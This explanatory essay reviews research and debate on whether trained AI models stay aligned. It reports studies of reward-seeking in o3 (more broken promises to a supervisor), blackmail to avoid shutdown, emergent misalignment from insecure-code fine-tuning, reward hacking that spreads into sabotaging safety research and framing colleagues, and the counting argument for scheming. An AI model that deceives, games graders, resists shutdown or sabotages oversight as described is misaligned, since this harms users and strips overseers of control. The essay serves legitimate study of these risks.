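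Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, sounds closer to the second group. In November 2025 he argued that alignment is still a hard, unsolved problem, though he considers current models quite well aligned. The post *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* summarises two of his reasons. AI will become harder to supervise as it becomes more intelligent than people, and people still can't make sure that a model has good goals and isn't just behaving well while hiding bad ones.

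Hubinger also worries about training models on long tasks in which gaining resources and influence leads to higher scores. Any model that scores well on such tasks has to be good at gaining resources and influence. It may start with the friendly dispositions of its human examples, but it will keep them only if they are compatible with a high score. He still thought each of the problems he described had a less than 50% chance of leading to catastrophe.

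Garriga-Alonso, who had argued that alignment was going well by default, replied that a prediction based on the older case for pessimism had already failed. On that view, artificial intelligence would look like ruthless optimisation by the time it reached roughly human level, but developers instead got systems that resemble a multitude of people. He accepted that most mathematically possible goal-directed agents might fake good behaviour to protect their goals. But developers start with a model trained on human writing rather than picking from all possible agents, and he doubted that reinforcement learning would change the model enough to remove that influence.

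The failed prediction counts against anyone who thought intelligence and ruthlessness always go together. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who says imitators should be mild, although he said so after seeing how language models had turned out. Hubinger agreed that the human influence on current models is real and called it the main hope for future ones. So he and Garriga-Alonso mostly disagree about how strong that influence is and how strongly future training will counteract it.

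They also disagree about whether people will see failures in time. Garriga-Alonso expects each generation of AI to help align the next, and people to learn from their mistakes as engineers do when a bridge falls. Suppose this happens ten times, with a 95% chance of preserving good values each time. The chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. If people notice and repair four out of five failures, the chance of good values lasting through all ten rises to about 90%.

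Hubinger's main fear is a failure that nobody notices. If developers had a misaligned model help design its successor, the model could secretly sabotage the safety research and pass its own goals to the successor, even if it couldn't take over the world itself. It might do this by reversing a sign in an experiment, which takes so little planning that its written reasoning might not mention it. Another participant answered that being limited to sabotage that needs so little planning would still greatly restrict what a model could do.

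### What the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores what a model does. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader scores highly will behave identically as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second disposition reward-seeking and describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

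They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a world in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents had the preferences the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

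Grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and the leadership doesn't) − (rate of double quotes when the leadership prefers them and the grader doesn't)

If the first rate is 80% and the second is 30%, for example, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The researchers kept the preferences out of the model's instructions because the model might disbelieve them or realise that it was being tested. They made the grader and the leadership disagree because a model given only the grader's preferences might assume that everybody shares them. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

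Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They tested three choices of programming style and set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. For this they trained 36 separate copies of each snapshot and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The models increasingly sided with the grader as the reinforcement learning run went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

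The researchers also tested honesty, because using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. In one exercise, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular tool, but it can't finish its task without it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
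| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. A second exercise, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, produced the same pattern.

Even before it read any of the invented documents, the late snapshot broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task therefore changed little, but documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty made it more honest than the early snapshot. After reinforcement learning, the model could still be honest, but its honesty depended much more on what it expected to earn a high score. This is close to Byrnes's prediction that "it's bad to lie" would turn into "it's bad to get caught lying".

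It also weakens the evidence from clean test records. A reward-seeking model that realises it is being tested for honesty will be honest, and Højmark and colleagues point out that its good score won't show what it would do without a grader. Punishing it for lying might not help either, because it might learn only that this particular grader penalises lies.

The method seems sound. The researchers trained three models, each to please one known party, and the method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one style choice rose from 33 points to 86. For the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring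 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports that these results matched Redwood's impression of how deeply each model had learned to cheat.

It is less certain that the result holds for other models. The o3 snapshots lacked the safety training that developers normally give a model before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or at least not enough of it to measure.

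### Why a habit spreads

The difference may arise because some training is more varied. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a simple mathematical model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a developer can run a million practice attempts. If they are all on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced a million times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 10,000 kinds of task, each such trick can be reinforced only 100 times. But working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task, so that habit can still be reinforced a million times.

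In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a way to measure such effects in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They introduced a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and checked it against real training runs. They too predict that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking.

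That is a problem for developers, who usually correct a bad habit learned on one kind of task by training on more kinds. But honesty can also be useful on every task, if graders reliably reward it. Varied training should therefore be safer when its graders are harder to fool. Graders are easier to fool on very difficult tasks, which are also where models go furthest beyond human examples.

The same training may also make models' reasoning harder to read. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied why models sometimes drift into strange or apparently nonsensical language when they reason. He proved that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers allows this drift to continue without limit, while training on written examples does not. In his experiments, the drift appeared specifically when a model was learning to do something that nobody could have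 got it to do before this training. He also proved that developers can't restrict the drift without restricting the model's expected score.

A model that has only imitated people reasons in their language because it learned to. When it is trained to find its own way to an answer, only the answer affects its score, so nothing keeps the reasoning readable. The lack of plotting in models' written reasoning is some of the best evidence that current models are benign, and people may lose that evidence when models move beyond what people can do.

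### Training that carries over

Other experiments suggest that developers can teach good behaviour that extends well beyond the training examples. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train older Claude models not to do this.

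According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, Clauday's summary of the research, a model that blackmailed in 22% of runs still did so in 15% after training on examples of good responses. When the same responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

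The result from training on advice is more interesting, because the model practised helping someone else with a dilemma and then behaved better when it faced one itself. It can't have done this by memorising the test answers. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, also cut misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

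Reinforcement learning can also make good behaviour more general. In June 2026 OpenAI reported mixing a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. This is evidence against a simple version of Byrnes's view, in which reinforcement learning can only weaken what a model learned from people.

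Neither study rules out reward-seeking. A model that had learned that graders tend to like ethical behaviour would also have improved on many different tests. Researchers could check for this by using Højmark and colleagues' method to train the improved models on documents saying that graders no longer care about ethics. If the models still behaved well, that would be much better evidence that the original training had changed their goals.

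Others at Anthropic are less encouraged by how far such training reaches. Jack Lindsey, of its interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings, wrote in December 2026 that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some kinds of training carried over much better than others. But their successes were in carrying behaviour over from one kind of written scenario to another, which is a much smaller step than the move to an AI that can do things no person can.

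### Asking the models

If good values tend to reinforce themselves, a model that is already fairly good should want to become better, and might stay good while helping to design its successors. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* tested this idea by asking 22 models from five developers which changes to themselves they would want. All of them rejected clearly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive or hostile.

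They differed much more on everything else. The post uses a correlation to measure how closely a model's preferences followed alignment, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Anthropic's models scored between 0.62 and 0.72, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.037, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The author concluded that models don't drift towards alignment by themselves, so developers have to aim for it, and became considerably more pessimistic as a result.

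The large differences suggest that a model's stated preferences depend on how its developer trained it. This is partly encouraging, because it means training can produce a model that at least says it wants to be good. A lack of interest in becoming more aligned is also different from a wish to become less aligned, and no model in the study expressed a wish to be hostile.

A model's statements about itself are weak evidence. Developers train models on how to talk about themselves, so the answers may reflect that training and reveal little about how a model would act if it could really modify itself. A reward-seeking model also has a reason to give the answer its questioner seems to want. For example, when Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by openly describing a conflict, one model said it should side with users because graders would reward that.

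### How human a safe AI needs to be

The argument so far has assumed that resemblance to people keeps AI benign, so losing it would be dangerous. Carlsmith questions this in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He thinks it quite plausible that AI systems built with current methods already have strange motives and will continue to have them, but he doubts that this makes catastrophe as likely as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

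He agrees with them about one kind of AI, which pursues its own goals for the distant future as hard as it can. Such an AI's goals would have to be almost exactly right, since even a small flaw could lead to a world that people would find worthless. But the usual argument for AI risk implies that even an AI with perfect goals would take over to achieve them, so making an AI's long-term goals more human would not stop it from seizing power.

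Carlsmith would rather build AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue. The most important motives for this are about actions rather than outcomes. An agent that refuses to lie won't tell a lie now, even if its honesty will lead it to tell five lies later. It isn't trying to minimise the number of lies, whether its own or other people's. An AI could refuse to seize power in the same way. Its reasons might be quite alien, as long as they made it refuse in every dangerous situation it actually met.

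He compares this to image recognition. Programs that identify cats in photographs can make mistakes that no person would make, which shows that they don't see cats as people do. They are still reliable enough for many uses, including on photographs unlike those they learned from. But a mistaken label does little damage and is quickly noticed, so a useful cat detector needs far less reliability than a safe AI.

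Carlsmith also thinks that many pessimists treat the evidence from current models unevenly. They take strange or hostile behaviour in a new situation as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't take good behaviour in a new situation as a sign that it is easy. He notes that when current models misbehave, they mostly pursue aims that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of an inhuman long-term goal, but said this could change fast.

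His proposal doesn't avoid Byrnes's problem entirely, because people will also want AI that pursues difficult long-term results, such as building a business. Carlsmith replies that an AI can pursue such results because it is instructed to, just as a virtuous person may work hard to save children without wanting power over the future. Customers also want results within years, and there is little commercial demand for AI that plans for the rest of time.

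An AI that searches hard for ways to get results will also search for ways around any rule that hinders it. If developers teach it not to lie, it may find a way to gain power without technically lying. A long list of forbidden actions will probably have gaps, and a more capable AI will find more of them. A general unwillingness to take power would have fewer gaps, but developers would have to make it apply even to schemes no person had thought of.

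For this reason Carlsmith doesn't want to rely on motives alone. He would also limit what AI systems can do, so that they give up little by not going rogue and would probably fail if they tried. He has most hope for systems of intermediate ability, which could do a great deal of safety research before anyone built something much more powerful. He says it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on AI that is more intelligent than people, and has motives strange to us, to turn down power. If people have to do this, he wants them to stop as soon as they can.

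## Models that turned out harmful

People who worry about AI have existence proofs of their own in models that turned out harmful, though these are fairly recent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals, and the case for concern then rested mostly on conceptual arguments. Researchers have since produced many harmful models, some deliberately and some unexpectedly.

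A harmful model shows that training doesn't always produce benign models, but not that training usually goes wrong. Nor does one benign agent, such as a kind librarian, show that training usually goes right. Anyone who dismisses one of these examples as only an existence proof can't consistently use the other to predict how training will usually turn out.

The symmetry is in the logic, though, and the stakes may be lopsided, because a single bad system might be enough for a catastrophe.

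### Six thousand pieces of bad code

The best-known case began with a preprint by Jan Betley and co-authors in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, reviews and extends that work. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asked for help with some code, and the reply was code with a security hole and no warning.

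A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, and did so for more than 80% of new requests. Its behavior also changed in ways unrelated to code. It might suggest that a bored user try the expired pills in the medicine cabinet, or answer a request for philosophical thoughts about AI by saying that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

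They compared the model with three control groups:

- models fine-tuned in nearly the same way on secure code
- models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests
- models fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security

None of the three comparison models became harmful in the same broad way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues infer that the harm came from the apparent intent behind the replies. Secretly adding a security hole to a stranger's program suggests malice, while supplying one to a teacher who asked for it does not.

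The effect varied a lot by model. It was almost absent in weaker ones, and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model than GPT-4o. Other kinds of training data produced it too. Other researchers got rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues even managed it with lists of numbers, which they had collected from a model told to be evil. (Numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often.)

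Six thousand examples of insecure code are a tiny amount of text compared with everything GPT-4o had already learned from, so a model that seems benign can need very little further training before it praises Nazis. According to work that Betley and colleagues summarise, training on fewer harmless examples afterwards greatly reduced the misbehaviour, and at least 75% of the code had to be insecure to cause it. A few bad files that slip into a training set are therefore unlikely to have this effect. But companies often fine-tune models for narrow purposes, and a model's good record before that training may not tell them much about how it will behave afterwards.

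One explanation is that a model trained on human writing has learned to imitate both villains and decent people. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature in a model's internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona", and training on insecure code strengthened it. If this is right, the human starting point that Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso value includes harmful patterns of behavior as well as good ones.

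These models say appalling things and give dangerous advice, but by the standard used for benign agents, talking about enslaving humanity doesn't count as trying to do it. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and accept that their tests may not predict practical harm.

The percentages also need to be interpreted carefully. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one set of answers in several ways in *Position*, a paper arguing that research of this kind needs stronger evidence. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the AI model used as judge and the cutoff for misalignment. They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour. Some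 apparent misalignment may just be the damage that any unusual training does to a model's good behaviour.

This doesn't explain the 20% for GPT-4o, because the same model did not become misaligned after training on secure code. But it casts doubt on smaller effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the insecure-code experiment on an open model, Olmo 3 32B. Misalignment rose by about 4 points, no more than it did when Llama was trained on toilet humour.

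### Cheating that spread

Few developers would train a model to sabotage its users' code, but many accidentally reward cheating, which is why a study that Anthropic published in November 2025 attracted so much attention. The researchers, some of them from Redwood Research, took a model that had completed only the first stage of training and taught it how to cheat on coding tasks, through either invented documents or hints in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because the cheats worked on them.

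The model learned to cheat constantly, as expected. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reported that it also, unexpectedly, became dishonest and malicious in other situations. In tests it cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and sabotaged safety research. In one scenario, a hacking group offered to free it from its constraints in return for a way into a customer's system. It declined, but its written reasoning shows that it did so because it thought it would probably be caught. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

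Anthropic's remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, resembles the third control group in the insecure-code experiment. Cheating with permission is like bluffing at poker, which doesn't make someone a liar because all the players have agreed to it.

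Three groups have since tried something similar on other models, with mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution could not pass. Learning to cheat again led to wider misbehaviour, but models that learned to cheat under the permissive instruction scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

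Golechha and colleagues at AISI trained four open models, which usually learned to cheat, but the effects on their other behavior were erratic. One version of Olmo 3 7B framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from the insecure-code study. In a second training run that differed only in its random starting point, the rate of framing fell from 65% to 39%. The permissive instruction made no clear difference, and the highest rates of misaligned behavior on two of the tests came from models given instructions of this kind.

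*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, describes models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on a wide variety of coding tasks, without being told how. The cheating became habitual and carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, but the models showed almost no other misbehaviour.

| Models | Did the researchers supply the cheats? | Misbehaviour beyond cheating |
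|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic's study) | Yes | Strong, across many tests |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Clear |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, four sizes | Yes | Some, inconsistent |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | No | Almost none |

Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that planted documents about "reward hacking" may lead a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a villain. They also offer more ordinary explanations, such as too little training. Both of their models did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. Four studies with so many differences between them are too few to show what makes cheating spread. It spreads under some conditions and not others, so no single rate describes it.

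This remedy also has limits. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way on insecure code rarely misbehave by default, but do so readily if their instructions say that they are evil, and to some extent if the instructions merely mention insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave misbehaviour in place that appears only in certain contexts. In such cases, a clean result on standard tests is another sample that leaves out the situations in which the model misbehaves.

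Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way of finding flaws. By every measure they used, the model came to believe this, affirming the view when asked and defending it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had read no such documents. Evidently a model can sincerely endorse an idea, as far as anyone can tell by asking, and later training can still change it as if it had never heard of the idea.

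### Found or built

Golechha and colleagues argue that a harmful model made in a laboratory is more useful if it arose in a way that could plausibly happen in practice. They think Anthropic's study meets this standard, because documents about reward hacking could easily end up in ordinary training data, and perhaps already have.

Whether anyone was trying to produce a harmful model matters for the same reason that it matters whether a benign mind was drawn at random or found by search. Suppose ordinary training produces a harmful model either once in 10 runs or once in 1,000. A team that sets out to build a harmful model might succeed 95% of the time in both cases, so its success doesn't help us tell which rate is right. A harmful model from a single ordinary run is 100 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so it should multiply our odds in favor of the first by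 100.

Selective reporting weakens this evidence. If developers carry out 500 ordinary runs and we hear only that at least one went wrong, that report is practically certain under the first hypothesis and about 39% likely under the second (1 − 0.999^500), so it favours the first by only about 2.5 to 1. An accident is good evidence about ordinary training only if we also know how many runs had no accident.

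The cases in this section fall at different points between the two extremes. Betley and colleagues chose the insecure code deliberately but didn't expect its effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. The result was unsought, but the training was unusual, so the study shows something about how models generalise but little about how often developers will cause the problem by accident. Anthropic's study used realistic tasks but supplied the ways to cheat. The 2026 incidents, in which Claude models attacked real companies during tests, are nearer the unsought end, since nobody had trained those models to be reckless.

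Engineered models can help to explain such accidents. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues describe a version of Claude they call Hacker-Opus. The model they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks before it learned to reward hack, and they consider this a reason to suspect that reward hacking caused recent incidents. The experiment supports that suspicion by showing that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but investigators still have to find out whether the models involved in those incidents had learned to reward hack.

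Failed attempts to build a harmful model deserve more attention, because they offer better reassurance than simply not having come across one. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling their models, during training, that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. The models kept cheating but didn't become malicious in other ways.

### Water birds

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase she had invented. But the researchers noted down the most impressive signs without working out how often a chimp would produce something similar by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace eventually recorded every exchange with a chimp named Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and found that the trainers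 had been prompting him without realising it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see the same mistakes in research on AI scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

Summerfield and colleagues, also at AISI, criticize the AI research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerating its results. One of their examples is the well-known story that GPT-4 deceived a worker it hired online, when a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. Another is a study in which models gave wrong answers after being told to, which may show only that models follow instructions. They also discuss models that waver between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down, which people call self-preservation, though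 nobody would worry if a model wavered between recommending two desserts.

They also quote the original paper on the share-trading model, which says that it studies a single example and will "treat this as an existence proof". That wording was careful, but others have since cited such papers as if they had established more.

These were fair criticisms of much of the work available in July 2025. They apply less to the insecure-code experiments, which had three control groups and reported rates, or to the AISI replication, which compared each cheating model with one trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. How much a missing control matters also depends on the claim. A single blackmail note, even in a contrived scenario, refutes a developer's claim that a model never blackmails anyone. But to assess a researcher's claim that models tend to blackmail people, we need to know how often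 they do it, in what circumstances, and compared with what.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster on stage without being one. This is a good reason not to infer a model's real wishes from its behavior in a fictional scenario. The comparison is less reassuring when the model has access to other people's computers, as the Claude models did in the 2026 incidents, because a model that is only playing a role can still do harm.

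### Acting before the odds are known

Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the danger might be serious. Some people would act before the better evidence arrives. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that the tobacco industry exploited this in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s.

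Some simple arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on an extra month of safety tests before releasing a model. The harm it has in mind would cost $10 billion, and the tests would prevent it half the time. If p is the chance of the harm without the tests, they are worth running when

p × 0.5 × $10 billion > $10 million

which means whenever p is above 0.2%.

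A developer who believes the harm is impossible will skip the tests. Suppose somebody then demonstrates the harm in one model. The developer still doesn't know how likely it is, but now thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability is only 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 20. The average is about 0.5%, so the tests would prevent an expected loss of about $25 million. The developer should therefore run them, even though it is 90% confident that they will turn out to be a waste of money.

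On the same numbers, a study that revealed the correct value of p would save the developer an average of about $8.5 million by letting it skip the tests in the 90% of cases where they aren't needed. This fits the view of Casper and colleagues that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks.

The demonstration matters only because it changed the developer's probabilities. If it had raised the chance of the worse case to only 1%, the average would be about 0.06% and the tests would not be worth their price. The original figures would not justify a $100 million precaution either. People can imagine any number of disasters, and they can't decide which ones to spend money on just by knowing that each is possible. When the feared loss is human extinction, the decision may depend almost entirely on a guess at a small probability.

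Gupta and colleagues sensibly suggest that evidence of a model misbehaving in some setting, even without an explanation of why, is enough to justify monitoring it, investigating further and reporting incidents, but not describing it as a schemer. Benign examples can guide research spending in the same way. If finding out how some people came to care about the weak would cost a few million dollars, the research would be worthwhile even without a high chance of success.

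## Which minds a future AI should be compared with

To estimate roughly how likely something new is to turn out a certain way, people usually ask how often similar things have. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, does this by pointing out that about 100% of known minds are not ruthless. Byrnes responds by asking how one would "pick some random mind".

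The rest of the exchange shows how much the answer depends on the comparison group. Byrnes agrees that a random object is almost certain not to be a ruthless sociopath, because most objects, like clods of dirt, have no intelligence. The optimist then narrows the comparison to the only minds people have encountered, human minds and language models.

Byrnes rejects this group because the AI that worries him learns by reinforcement and plans ahead. He says that expecting it to resemble a language model because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a person because both are animals. He compares it instead with the reinforcement learners and planning programs of the 2010s. Researchers who built them, he says, know from experience that such programs are ruthless by default, when they work at all. The other side has reason to doubt this comparison too, because most of those programs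 played games or controlled simulated robots, and they were far less capable than the systems Byrnes has in mind.

### One case, many classes

Any single case belongs to many classes, and the base rate differs from one class to another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both rates could be correct, but a doctor couldn't tell from them whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, to Madeira.

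Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only the view that probabilities are frequencies but also rival accounts, including some that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. In his view, the accounts that escape it do so by leaving it unclear why anyone should use probability as a guide. Hájek separates two questions. The first is what the probability of an event really is, and he thinks this question goes away once we accept that every probability is relative to some description. Smith has one chance as an Englishman and another as a patient, but no chance independent of any description. The second question is which of these chances the doctor should act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

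A common rule for choosing a comparison class is to use the narrowest one with reliable figures. A doctor treating an English patient with tuberculosis would look for figures on English people with tuberculosis. For an AI more capable than people, the narrowest class is empty, so we have to widen it by dropping some feature. If we drop "more capable than people" and keep "made by machine training", the class contains current models. We could instead drop the training and keep "able to overpower everyone nearby", which gives us the East India Company in Bengal, or humans who keep chickens. The rule doesn't determine which feature to drop.

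The problem is milder for forecasters who make many predictions and can check them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can then greatly reduce it, although they can't settle any individual case. An insurer with a million customers can discover that its figures for English people are wrong for those with tuberculosis, and correct them. Forecasters can't correct a prediction about the first AI that could take control in this way, because that case will occur only once.

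Even people who compare AI with the same class of minds may draw different conclusions. Minai thinks humans and trained animals are the right comparison for advanced AI, and therefore expects only "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. On this view we can't have more, because the autonomy and creativity an agent needs to be useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. Minai also thinks that any generally intelligent agent will need a drive for self-preservation, and lists dominance-seeking among the drives that grow out of it. LeCun and Zador, who also reasoned from animals, concluded that AI needs neither drive.

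Forecasters take the "outside view" when they set aside the details of a case and predict from how similar cases turned out. This works well for planning projects, because people usually finish later than they expect and would predict better by asking how long similar projects took. In a 2010 post on LessWrong, Yudkowsky accepted this but objected to people who use the phrase to end an argument. A student's last ten essays are a good guide to the next one because they all come from much the same source. The first machine more intelligent than people has no such predecessors, and each side of the argument can pick a reference class that supports its view. Yudkowsky elsewhere calls this "reference class tennis".

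That complaint applies to alarming comparisons too. Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim that trained AIs will be alien with an analogy to evolution, which is only one case to generalise from. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises them for using this analogy instead of evidence, and for offering no theory that data could refute.

### The space of possible minds

A future AI could also be compared with all possible minds, rather than only known ones. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces this idea to Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper on the structure of the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, used it to argue that "What will AIs do?" is a trick question. He maps all of humanity as a tiny dot in this space, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Two AI designs might be less alike than a person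 and a petunia, which at least share some molecular machinery.

Yudkowsky considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of these minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do. His argument applies equally to the claims that every intelligent machine would be kind and that every one would be ruthless.

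The huge number of minds doesn't help us estimate probabilities, though. For example, the claim that every one of those minds would fit on a 125-gigabyte drive has just as many chances to be false, yet it has no exceptions.

Developers also can't reach most of the space of possible minds. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, calls the picture of a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner "extremely misleading". Real data with many dimensions usually cluster in a very thin part of the space, so Pope suggests picturing a sparse hairball with vast gaps between the strands. In one experiment Pope cites, researchers trained a network with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers to recognise images by adjusting them in only 40 independent ways. Powerful models also learn mostly from human text, which Pope expects to make them more like people than their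 design alone would.

This is a good reason not to treat a future AI as a random draw from all possible minds. But even a small region of possible minds could still contain harmful ones. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to recommend enslaving humanity, so some harmful models are evidently very close to benign ones. The influence of human text may also weaken as models learn more from their own attempts at tasks.

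### Counting the ways to go wrong

The optimist's mistake was to treat the share of known minds that are benign as the chance that the next mind will be benign. Pessimists sometimes make the opposite mistake with possible minds, arguing that a trained AI will probably have goals incompatible with human survival because only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with it.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a more careful version of this counting argument. He defines scheming as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will get a high score only if it wants gold coins, something very closely tied to them, or the score itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time. Whichever it wants, it will collect coins during training to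 keep that goal intact and pursue it later. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore score well, so according to the argument, training will probably produce a schemer.

Even if most possible minds aren't benign, Carlsmith doesn't think it follows that a future AI probably won't be. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories routinely build working cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. He also imagines guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

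In another of his examples, there are 2^100 scheming goals for every goal of any other kind, and each step of training can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and training a large model may take more than a million. This helps only if something in training favors non-schemers, since both kinds of model score well. Training might favor them because scheming takes extra thought, which a model could otherwise spend on its task.

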